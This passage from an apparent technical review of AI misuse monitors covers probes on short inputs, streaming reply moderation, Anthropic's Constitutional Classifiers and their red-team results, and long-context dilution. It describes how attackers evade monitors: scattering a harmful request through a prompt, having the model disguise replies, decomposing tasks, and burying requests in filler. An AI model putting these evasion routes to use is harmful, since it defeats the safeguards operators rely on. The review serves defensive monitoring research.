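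Both Ronchetti and Kramár and colleagues tested how well monitors built from short examples work on long inputs. A monitor for inputs of a few tokens has the opposite problem, since most of its training examples will be longer than the messages it checks. The closest evidence comes from two side results of the audit, neither of which involves inputs of one to ten tokens. Using a single bank of mixed lengths lowered the AUC for harmful content on short prompts from 0.810 to 0.791 on Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 on Gemma, with both branches combined. On medium-length hallucination inputs, many of them shorter than anything in the long bank, switching to that bank lowered the activation branch's average AUC from 0.710 to 0.649, but the same switch helped on harmful content of that length.

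### Length as a clue

A probe can also learn length itself as a sign of harm. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes meant to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in emails, files or web pages that a model reads. Researchers usually test such a probe by comparing the moment when the model reads the hidden instruction with earlier or later moments in the same conversation, which also differ in the amount of new text.

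Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used neither the text nor the activations, only four numbers about the position in the conversation and three about the length of the text. With position alone, it reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86, and adding length raised them to 0.91 to 0.98. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the same test, but they clearly did not need to detect the attack to score that high.

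A stricter test compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the hidden instruction. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments. Training the probes on such matched pairs and on harmless text in the same format as the attacks reduced the median to 17% in applications that the probes had seen in training.

The same thing could happen with short messages. If the harmful examples in a training set are mostly full requests and the harmless ones include many greetings and one-line replies, a probe can do well by treating short messages as harmless. It would then miss a harmful four-word request. If the harmless examples are mostly long documents, the probe could learn the opposite and flag "hello". Training the probe on both harmful and harmless examples of each length, including the very shortest, might prevent this.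 A similar remedy worked for Kale and Vishwanath, although they did not test it on message length.

### The unusual first token

Few-token inputs may also cause trouble because of how the monitored model works. In a step called attention, a language model updates each token's activations with a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the first token has nothing before it, so all the weight goes to that token.

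Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, explain why this matters. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when a model averages them, so the average tends to be shorter than the vectors that went into it. In a simplified model, where every vector has length 1 and α measures how strongly they share a common direction, the expected squared length of the average is

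α² + (1 − α²) · (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where p₁ to pₙ are the attention weights. For the first token there is one weight, equal to 1, so the expression equals 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum of squares is only 0.1 and the result is smaller.

Measurements in Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this. The output vector of the first layer's attention step had an average length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.73 at the fifth, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. Three quarters of the drop happens within the first nine tokens, roughly the span of a few-token input.

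Later layers amplify the difference. After two blocks of layers, the first token's activations in this model are very large and point in nearly the same direction regardless of the text. Researchers call such large values massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise describes an abrupt amplification at one layer, after which the first token's activations hardly vary between inputs.

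Later tokens then attend heavily to this position, which makes it an "attention sink". Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first position, which holds a special marker for the start of the text. They argue that this is useful because a part of the model that has nothing to add at some token can attend to the marker, which contributes very little, and so leave the token's activations almost unchanged. Without this option, they argue, repeated averaging would make the tokens' activations more and more alike. When they removed the marker from Gemma 7B's input, changing one word altered the activations of the other tokens much more.

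The strength of the effect depends on the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models had massive activations only when the start marker was present, while the Gemma-3 models had smaller ones without it. In a pilot with small models, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that adding a gate to the attention step halved the largest values. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traced an eight-token text through newer models that mix two kinds of attention and found that the largest values still appeared mainly at the first word and the first full stop.

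### How the first token could mislead a probe

None of these studies of the first token tested a misuse probe, so the token's effect on such a probe's score for few-token inputs is an inference. Suppose a probe gives the first position a score of −3 regardless of the text. Under mean pooling, that one token lowers the average by 1.0 in a three-token input and by 0.01 in a 300-token input. Training could adjust the probe's weights to cancel the effect, but the error on long prompts is so small that training on them would do little to correct it.

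If the constant score were high instead, maximum pooling would flag everything. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) reports what looks like a similar result for probes that read only the final token of a prompt. These probes caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. When Doda could locate the original request within a missed prompt, the same probe always gave a high score at that request, so the evidence was present earlier and had faded by the end.

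Taking the maximum score over all tokens caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless question in XSTest. Those questions are short, so a build-up of rare errors cannot easily explain a 100% false positive rate. A token that appears in every prompt and always scores high would explain it. Another plausible explanation is that the probe was trained only on final tokens, so its scores at other positions were unreliable. Doda does not say which positions produced the high scores.

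Doda also tried a method that tracks the activations through the user's own text and scores how much more the sequence resembles harmful training prompts than harmless ones. It caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest questions. Although Doda divided the score by the number of tokens, longer XSTest questions still tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48.

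In a chat service, the user's first word usually comes after a start marker and other fixed text, known as the chat template, and often after a system prompt too. The word therefore avoids the first position's unusual effects. But if the probe also pools over the template, the surrounding text can outweigh a short message, as it may have done with the greetings in Claude Code. For example, with a hypothetical 25 template tokens, a one-word message would be only 4% of the input. Bajwa and Poesio found that template tokens made up 53% of the tokens in a typical training example for one of their probes, and excluded them because they diluted the signal.

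Leaving out the template seems sensible for any probe that scores short messages, because it removes the first position and most of the dilution. Testers could check for any remaining distortion by scoring the same few words with different amounts of neutral text in front of them.

### Asking the model to classify the message

The opposite approach is to add text. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a 29-token instruction to the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, before the model writes any response. The service then discards the instruction and answers the user's original message. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the message.

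David and Fomin tested the idea on 13 collections of prompts, nine of which contained malicious ones, and always tested the probe on a collection it had not seen in training. The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 percentage points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model whose AUC was already near the maximum. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. An unrelated sentence of similar length had no effect on Llama or Qwen, though it helped Gemma somewhat. The improvement therefore came mostly from asking the model to classify the prompt, even with meaningless labels.

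The meaning of the labels mattered more at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, naming the real classes raised Llama's catch rate by 19.6 percentage points, while the A and B labels lowered it by 8.4. David and Fomin consider the sizes of these changes uncertain because a catch rate at one strict threshold is noisy. However, the real labels beat A and B on all nine malicious collections for both Llama and Gemma.

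It is still unclear why the instruction works. In Gemma, different kinds of malicious prompt shifted the activations in nearly unrelated directions without added text, but in similar directions with it. A probe trained on some kinds of attack could then recognise others more easily. But the directions were already well aligned in Llama and Qwen, and Llama's AUC still improved the most.

The instruction could plausibly help with tiny inputs, although the study did not report results by length. The probe would always read the same final token, with at least 29 tokens before it, whether the user had typed one word or a page. It would therefore avoid the unusual first position, and short and long inputs would be more alike. The instruction would also prompt the model to process a bare noun as something to judge, when it might otherwise mainly be preparing a clarifying question.

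The benefit of adding the instruction probably depends on how the probe pools activations. David and Fomin also found gains for mean, attention and maximum-style probes, but on ordinary prompts. If a mean-pooling probe includes the instruction in its average, a one-token message would supply just one of 30 tokens, so reading only the last token looks safer for very short inputs. All the inputs were also single-turn. If a user says "yes" in the middle of a conversation, the activations at the end of the instruction would draw on the earlier messages too. Nobody appears to have tested whether the instruction makes the probe better at using them.

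## How much of a reply must a monitor see before it can decide?

Like an appended instruction, the model's reply gives a monitor more text than the user typed, and the model has to write it anyway. Chat services usually display a reply as the model writes it, so a monitor that waits for the full reply may decide only after the user has read it. Streaming moderation avoids this by scoring the reply while the model is still writing and stopping it if the score gets too high.

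A streaming monitor bases its first scores on only a few tokens. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example of a reply that starts to say what a chemical synthesis would require and could still become a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. A streaming monitor can therefore make two mistakes that a monitor of finished replies cannot. It can cut off a reply that would have stayed harmless, or it can flag a harmful one after the user has seen the harmful part.

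### The price of waiting

In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) measured this trade-off on 813 harmful replies from a test set that marks the first harmful sentence in each. They compared a streaming guard model, a probe called SingProbe and their own system, ToRA, which adds a small trained component to the model that writes the reply. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless replies, and then at most 1%. They measured delay as the median number of tokens between the start of the harm and the flag.

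| Monitor | Caught at 5% false alarms | Delay | Caught at 1% false alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |

With the stricter limit, all three monitors caught fewer harmful replies and took longer to catch them. The guard model missed 39% instead of 15%, and its delay more than doubled.

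A service can make up for some of the monitor's delay by briefly holding back the newest tokens. For the guard model at the 1% limit, a buffer of 17 tokens would keep the harmful text off the screen in about half of the cases the guard caught, but it would not help with replies the guard never flagged. If the language model writes 50 tokens a second, this buffer makes the user wait an extra third of a second.

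### How early the evidence arrives

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tested how well classifiers do with only part of a reply. They took about 6,000 prompts, more than half of them labelled malicious, from four public collections and had seven open-weight models answer each one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. On a sample of 1,050 replies, it agreed with one human annotator 95% of the time and with the other 93%.

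Only 3.66% of the 41,944 prompt-reply pairs were harmful, and the prompt alone was a poor guide to which ones. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18.

Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts with their full replies. They then tested the classifiers on new prompts with 0% to 100% of each reply, in steps of 10%. At 0%, the input contained only the prompt.

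The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is another name for the catch rate. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the AUPRC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about the share of harmful items, which was 0.036 in this test. The AUPRC suits rare harms because a classifier that raises many false alarms for each harmful item it catches gets a low score, even if its AUC is high.

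| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, full reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

Given the first 30% of the reply, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they reached on the full reply. For four of the five, most of the gain came within the first 10%.

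Those percentages slightly overstate how informative the opening of the reply was. All the classifiers except Llama Guard reached 55% to 72% of their full-reply score before they saw any of the reply. Llama Guard's scores show more clearly what the reply adds, since they rose from near chance to about 0.78 at the 30% mark.

In the test set of 6,998 pairs, Llama Guard's published precision and recall imply that it caught about 212 of the 249 harmful replies from the prompt alone, with roughly 2,800 false alarms. With the full reply, it caught about 218, with 73 false alarms. The other classifiers did much better on the same prompts, so Llama Guard's low prompt-only score does not show that the prompts were uninformative. Llama Guard was designed to read replies too, and Mishra and colleagues think it relies on them more. A classifier trained on prompts alone might have done better, but they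 did not train one.

Much of the early evidence is probably whether the model refuses or agrees. "I can't help with that" and "Sure, here is how" differ from the first word, and the labels depended on whether the model had complied. A reply that starts innocently and turns harmful later would be harder to classify early.

A percentage is also hard to use in a live monitor, because the reply's length isn't known until it ends. Thirty per cent is 15 tokens of a 50-token reply but 300 of a 1,000-token one. Mishra and colleagues tested each point separately and did not run a monitor that could stop a reply at any of them, so they did not measure how much harmful text would get through.

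### Flagging the prompt instead of the reply

If nearly every harmful reply in the training data is harmful from its first token, a monitor can flag replies early and correctly even if it ignores the reply and judges only the prompt. Only 2.2% of the harmful replies in *HaloGuard 2.0*'s first training set had any harmless text before the harm.

The developers tested the resulting guard on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless one, though it presumably would have in a few pairs if its flags had depended on the replies. On the harmful replies, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

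To correct this, the developers trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 further replies, pairing each harmless reply with a harmful one to the same prompt. About half of the harmful replies began harmlessly. The released guard's weights are the average of the original's and the retrained copy's. On six standard benchmarks, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912 and the catch rate rose from 69.8% to 80.5%.

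The averaging undid part of the correction. In an earlier round of development, the retrained copy alone caught 72.6% of harm that began mid-reply, while the average of the two caught 47.6%. The developers still chose the average because it did better on the benchmarks overall.

Many of those benchmarks share the flaw in the training data. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, notes that most harmful replies in existing test sets turn harmful near the start, so a monitor can seem to detect harm quickly by reacting to the request. *PGuard* (2026) reports that, of the harmful replies its monitor caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the reply. It is hard to tell how many of those flags were well founded without knowing where the harm began.

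A team at Ant Group built a test that includes refusals of harmful requests, harmless replies to them, and harmful replies with long innocent openings. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model had a token-level AUC of 0.955 on an older dataset and 0.868 on the new test. SingProbe, which the team trained on both harmful and harmless replies to the same prompts, scored 0.960 on the new test.

### Training on unfinished replies

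A monitor trained only on finished replies can raise many more false alarms when it has to judge after every token. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on full replies. When it judged full replies, it caught 92.3% of the harmful ones and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. When it judged after each token, it caught 98.4% of the harmful replies but flagged 36.8% of the harmless ones.

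This seems to conflict with the good results Mishra and colleagues got from classifiers trained the same way, but those classifiers made one judgement at each test point and were scored by AUPRC, which measures ranking rather than errors at a fixed threshold. Li and colleagues' classifier could raise a false alarm at any of hundreds of tokens, so errors build up as they do with maximum pooling.

Their remedy, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual tokens. A language model first marked the harmful sentences in 29,000 prompt-reply pairs. The researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. The monitor also learns to judge the whole reply, and training penalizes it for rating a reply harmful but none of that reply's tokens harmful.

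The monitor stops a reply once it has flagged k tokens. Raising k increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but cut the catch rate from about 0.99 to 0.91. With k chosen on separate data, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 97.2% of harmful replies and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. It stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* checked these token labels by hand and found substantial noise. Harm often depends on how words combine, so it may not belong to any single word. The noise makes the training signal less exact, but the catch and false-alarm rates above are based on labels for whole replies.

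Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, judge replies sentence by sentence instead. They cut replies off at the ends of sentences and labelled each partial reply as safe, uncertain or unsafe. They trained their guard first on full conversations and then on these partial ones, with extra examples from around the first harmful sentence. In use, a buffer holds each new sentence while the guard checks it and the model writes the next one, so the user sees only text that has passed.

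Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful replies within the first two sentences and flagged 7.41% of harmless ones at some point. The false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2% depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, training on partial replies raised the share caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

On Yu and colleagues' own test set, waiting for a second sentence raised the share of harmful replies the guard caught from 54.6% to 89.8%. Their sentence chunks averaged only about ten tokens in the replies they used to measure delay. But they counted any flag within the first two sentences as a catch, even if the harm had not yet begun, so a guard that judged only the prompt could also do well.

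StreamGuard makes early flags an explicit aim. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained it to forecast where a reply is heading. For each partial reply in the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each, and an existing guard model scored the 16 results for harm. The training target is the average:

target = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16

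If 12 of 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75, even if the partial reply contains nothing harmful yet. A partial reply of just "The" normally gets a low target, because most of its continuations are harmless. Giving every token the label of the finished reply would train the monitor to label "The" as harmful whenever it opens a harmful reply.

Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 harmful replies as Zibakhsh and colleagues. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence, because harmful sentences usually open with neutral words. StreamGuard's largest version flagged 92.6% of the replies on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. It also flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless replies to alarming-sounding questions.

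The forecast depends on how the researchers build the targets. Using the highest continuation score instead of the average raised on-time flags to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms to 6.8%. With continuations from a single model, on-time flags were 93.8% for a Llama model and 85.9% for a Qwen model. A monitor trained on one model's likely continuations may therefore be worse at forecasting another model's.

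| Monitor | Training labels | Timing | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor (Li and colleagues) | Individual tokens and whole replies | After 18% of tokens on average | 97.2% | 2.3% |
| SentGuard (Yu and colleagues) | Partial replies, cut at sentence ends | Within two sentences | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| StreamGuard (Kavumba and colleagues) | Average harm of 16 continuations | By the end of the first harmful sentence | 92.6% (95.1% including late flags) | 4.5% |

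Readers cannot rank the three monitors from the table, because each row comes from different test data. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream model, for example, was on time for 89.9% of the replies in StreamGuard's test but caught an average of only 69.6% within two sentences on SentGuard's benchmarks. SentGuard and StreamGuard each beat it on their own tests. The Streaming Content Monitor's test replies came from the same collection as its training data, which probably improved its results.

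### What the reply adds to a one-word prompt

An input of only a few tokens often becomes much easier to judge once the model starts to answer. If a user writes "cancer" and the model asks a clarifying question, the question shows that nothing harmful has happened yet. When a user says "yes" to an offer of dangerous instructions, the instructions should appear in the first few sentences of the reply. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about models that read images as well as text, where the risk of an ambiguous request may become clear only during the reply.

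None of these studies reports results by prompt length, so the benefit for very short prompts is an inference. That benefit also depends on whether the monitor has learned to read replies.

The monitor still needs the prompt, and sometimes earlier messages, to interpret the reply. "Sure, here is the recipe" could come before instructions for making a cake or a poison. Streaming guards such as *HaloGuard 2.0* therefore read the prompt as context, as other exchange classifiers do, even though they score only the reply.

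A one-word confirmation can be harmful if the question was harmful, but a rule that requires a long run of high scores cannot flag it. The English version of *HaloGuard 2.0* flags a reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70. The multilingual version requires three high scores in a row, so it cannot flag a reply of one or two tokens. Benchmarks rarely reveal this weakness because they contain few harmful replies that short.

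Reading more of a reply helps a monitor only if the reply contains the harm. In a decomposition attack, a monitor could read an entire answer, such as a correct explanation of how a common network protocol works, and rightly score it as harmless. It would have no evidence that the same user was collecting the other pieces of a harmful answer.

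## What happens when a harmful request is scattered through one prompt?

When a harmful request is scattered through one prompt, the language model can piece it together and answer. A monitor may still miss the request because it reads only half of the exchange or because the pieces are a tiny share of a long text.

### Two classifiers, half an exchange each

A common design uses one classifier for prompts and another for replies. When a harmful request is scattered through a prompt, the prompt classifier receives only fragments, none of which states the harm. The reply classifier would normally catch the answer, but the prompt can also ask for a disguised reply that looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Both classifiers can then give low scores that are reasonable for the text they receive.

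A monitor that scores the prompt and the reply separately can miss the harm even if it combines the scores afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and that the prompt and the reply are each five times more likely to occur in a harmful exchange than in a harmless one. Multiplying the two ratios gives a probability of harm of only 0.25%. But if the reply makes sense only as an answer to the hidden request, the pair might be 100,000 times more likely to occur in a harmful exchange. A monitor that reads both together would then put the probability at 91%.

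Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers had this two-part design. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both parts on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anticipating part of this problem, they also trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code for the reply. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7%.

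Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more searching a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to almost any question in a dangerous field. Nobody found one, but the prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then ran a week-long public test in February 2025, and one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak.

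Cunningham and colleagues, who published the successor system in January 2026, report that in further testing attackers got past the input classifier by scattering harmful requests among harmless material, and past the output classifier by having the model disguise its replies. Such attacks also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

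### Reading both halves together

The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, starts from an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring as the model writes, reading each new batch of tokens together with the prompt. It can therefore catch a scattered request that it missed in the prompt, because the model often brings the pieces together as it answers. Cunningham and colleagues needed no special training for this classifier; they gave their standard input classifier the whole exchange.

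Red-teamers tested each version of the system and could earn up to $35,000 for a method that extracted answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Live queries refused | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) |
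|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe combined with a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. If it were no better than the old system, and the vulnerabilities were independent, a result this good would still occur about a quarter of the time. All three newer systems read whole exchanges, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between their combined rate and the old system's less than 5% of the time, so reading the whole exchange probably helps.

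Some of the gain may come from a more capable classifier rather than from the added context, because the exchange classifier was a larger language model than the old output classifier. The counts also cover every kind of attack, and Cunningham and colleagues give no separate figure for scattered requests.

### Bringing down the cost

Running a larger model over every reply increased compute by half. The next version was a cascade, in which a classifier about a third of the size screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a better classifier. A flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the operator can set a low threshold without refusing more requests. The added compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but the newer second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of 3, which leaves roughly 1.8 for the cascade.

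In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe that reads the activations of every layer of the monitored model. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and a classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than two classifiers used together. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, so each could catch some attacks the other missed.

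Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first system. The paper also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate on harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.05% was measured over a month in which the system scored live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the scores.

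That drop looks smaller in a closer comparison. The 0.38% was a statistically insignificant increase measured on 5,000 whole conversations, whereas the 0.05% is a share of single queries. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt version of the separate classifiers in the table, and the final system refused slightly more than the cascade before it. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

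### What remained vulnerable

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no method got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the bounty programme did not represent the strongest attackers. Its participants also found no fully detailed universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

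A service also can't count on attacks making the model less useful. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger Claude models lose little ability when jailbroken, and that an automated attack could still evade Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

Bugs in the surrounding software can also keep a correct flag from taking full effect. During the first red-teaming programme, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

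### From noisy token scores to a verdict

Cunningham and colleagues take two steps in training to keep stray high token scores from setting off the probe. First, they average each token's score zₜ with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The probe averages over 16 tokens, so one stray token has little effect, but a run of suspicious tokens still raises the average. If a training example has fewer than 16 tokens, the probe averages all of them and makes a single prediction.

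The second step lets the probe score an innocent opening as harmless even though the label covers the whole exchange. The researchers weight the training penalty at each position:

weight at position t = exp(z̄ₜ) / [sum of exp(z̄) over all positions]

Suppose nine positions in a harmful exchange have an average score of −4 and a tenth has a score of 2. The tenth gets 98% of the weight, so the probe receives almost no penalty for classifying the other nine as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the penalty on the highest-scoring position. This is useful for a live monitor, because one false alarm is enough to stop a reply.

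In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which requires storing only one number. If the running average passes a threshold, the separate classifier reads the exchange, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both training steps reduced the number of successful attacks, and using them together worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) builds on this method by requiring several windows to support a harmful verdict, which is meant to reduce false alarms from isolated keywords.

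A probe that smooths its scores across tokens could miss a scattered request in the prompt, since a fragment of a few tokens would almost disappear in the average. It could still detect the request in the reply, because the model's activations may reflect the combined request by the time it writes the answer. The evidence there could be sustained even if no fragment scored high in the prompt.

It is less certain whether the model itself detects the harm. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, each stated outright and also split into incomplete pieces. With no other text in the prompt, the models avoided fulfilling essentially all of the stated requests but only 55% of the split ones. When the prompt also contained 64,000 tokens of unrelated text, the figures were 95% and 42%.

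With the longest prompts and the most complex way of splitting, one open-weight model correctly reconstructed every harmless request but still fulfilled 60% of the harmful ones, so the models had not simply failed to put the pieces together. In a larger model from the same family, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of safe outcomes on the longest prompts from 12% to 63%.

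Fu and colleagues tested the models' own refusals, not monitors. But a prompted monitor is the same kind of model and could make the same mistake, especially if the operator limits its reasoning to save money. A probe might do better, because it can learn to recognise dangerous content in the activations even if the model doesn't refuse.

### A small share of a long text

Cunningham and colleagues limited the exchanges in their probe comparisons to 20,000 tokens, but prompts can be far longer. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how text length affects guard models. They placed each of a set of harmful and harmless samples from 17 safety benchmarks inside Wikipedia text, for a total of 256 to 32,768 words.

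Adding filler makes the input longer and the harmful sample a smaller share of it. To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set with no filler, repeating each harmful sample until it reached the required length. Inputs in that set get longer but remain entirely harmful.

| Input | Caught at 256 words | Caught at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sample inside Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
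| Harmful sample repeated to fill the space | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Across 13 guard models, the catch rate fell by an average of 51 percentage points with filler and 18 without it, so dilution seems to cause about two thirds of the loss. The split is approximate because repetition gives a guard many chances to detect the harm, which may hide some of the effect of length.

The drop in catch rate varied widely by model. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell from 84% to 69%, Llama Guard 3 from 66% to 15%, and WildGuard from 86% to almost zero, partly because about 40% of WildGuard's answers at the greatest length were not in a usable format. On average, false alarms hardly changed. Guards also did worse when the harmful sample was in the middle of the text than at the ends, with an average gap of 31 percentage points for prompts of about 16,000 words.

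A likely explanation is that filler takes attention away from the harmful sample. In six guards, the share of attention on the sample at the moment of the verdict fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs. When Chen and colleagues hid the filler in long inputs, the catch rate rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping only filler, in an amount equal to the harmful sample, lowered the rate to 24.0%, so shortening the input alone does not help.

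Added text may cause problems besides dilution. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, attached harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests, as a service might when it looks up background for the model. Five passages changed the guards' verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Most of the effect appeared with the first passage, and going up to ten made little difference for most guards. Dilution alone should have made ten passages do much more damage than one, so the guards may also have been trained on too few requests with documents attached.

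### What chunking gains

The simplest remedy for dilution is to split the input into chunks, run the guard on each one, and flag the whole input if the guard flags any chunk. A harmful paragraph that was 1% of the input may then make up most of its chunk.

Chen and colleagues tried this with six guards and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate and is high only when both are. Splitting 32,768-word inputs into 256-word chunks raised the average F1 from 40.2% to 78.1%. When the chunk size was chosen to suit each guard and input length, the average F1 across all lengths rose from 64.9% to 82.0%.

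Chunking gives a guard many more chances to raise a false alarm, as maximum pooling does for a probe. The next table shows the average share of harmless inputs that the six guards flagged.

| Total length | 64-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

Even rare errors on individual chunks can have this effect. With 256-word chunks, the longest inputs have 127 more chunks than the shortest. If errors were independent, false alarms on 0.36% of the extra chunks would raise the rate from 14.2% to 45.4%. The rate could be higher on real documents, because Chen and colleagues removed any Wikipedia passage that one of their screening guards flagged. A service could send long documents to a slower, more accurate monitor, but it could hardly block them on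 this evidence.

Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the text in one piece and sharpening the guard's attention in the parts of the network that respond most to harmful samples. Across all lengths, this raised F1 to 76.4%, but the false alarm rate also rose from 16.9% to 21.9%, compared with 29.4% for chunking. The method recovered less of the loss on the longest inputs than chunking did, and it requires access to the guard's internals.

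### When chunking cuts the request apart

The harmful sample was always complete in Chen and colleagues' tests, so a chunk could contain most or all of it. If a request is already in pieces, chunking may separate them further, much as a decomposition attack separates the parts of a task. In the worked example at the start of the report, a monitor that read five independent fragments together estimated a 24% probability of harm. If each fragment falls in a different chunk, the monitor's estimate for each is about 0.05%, which is too low to flag any of them.

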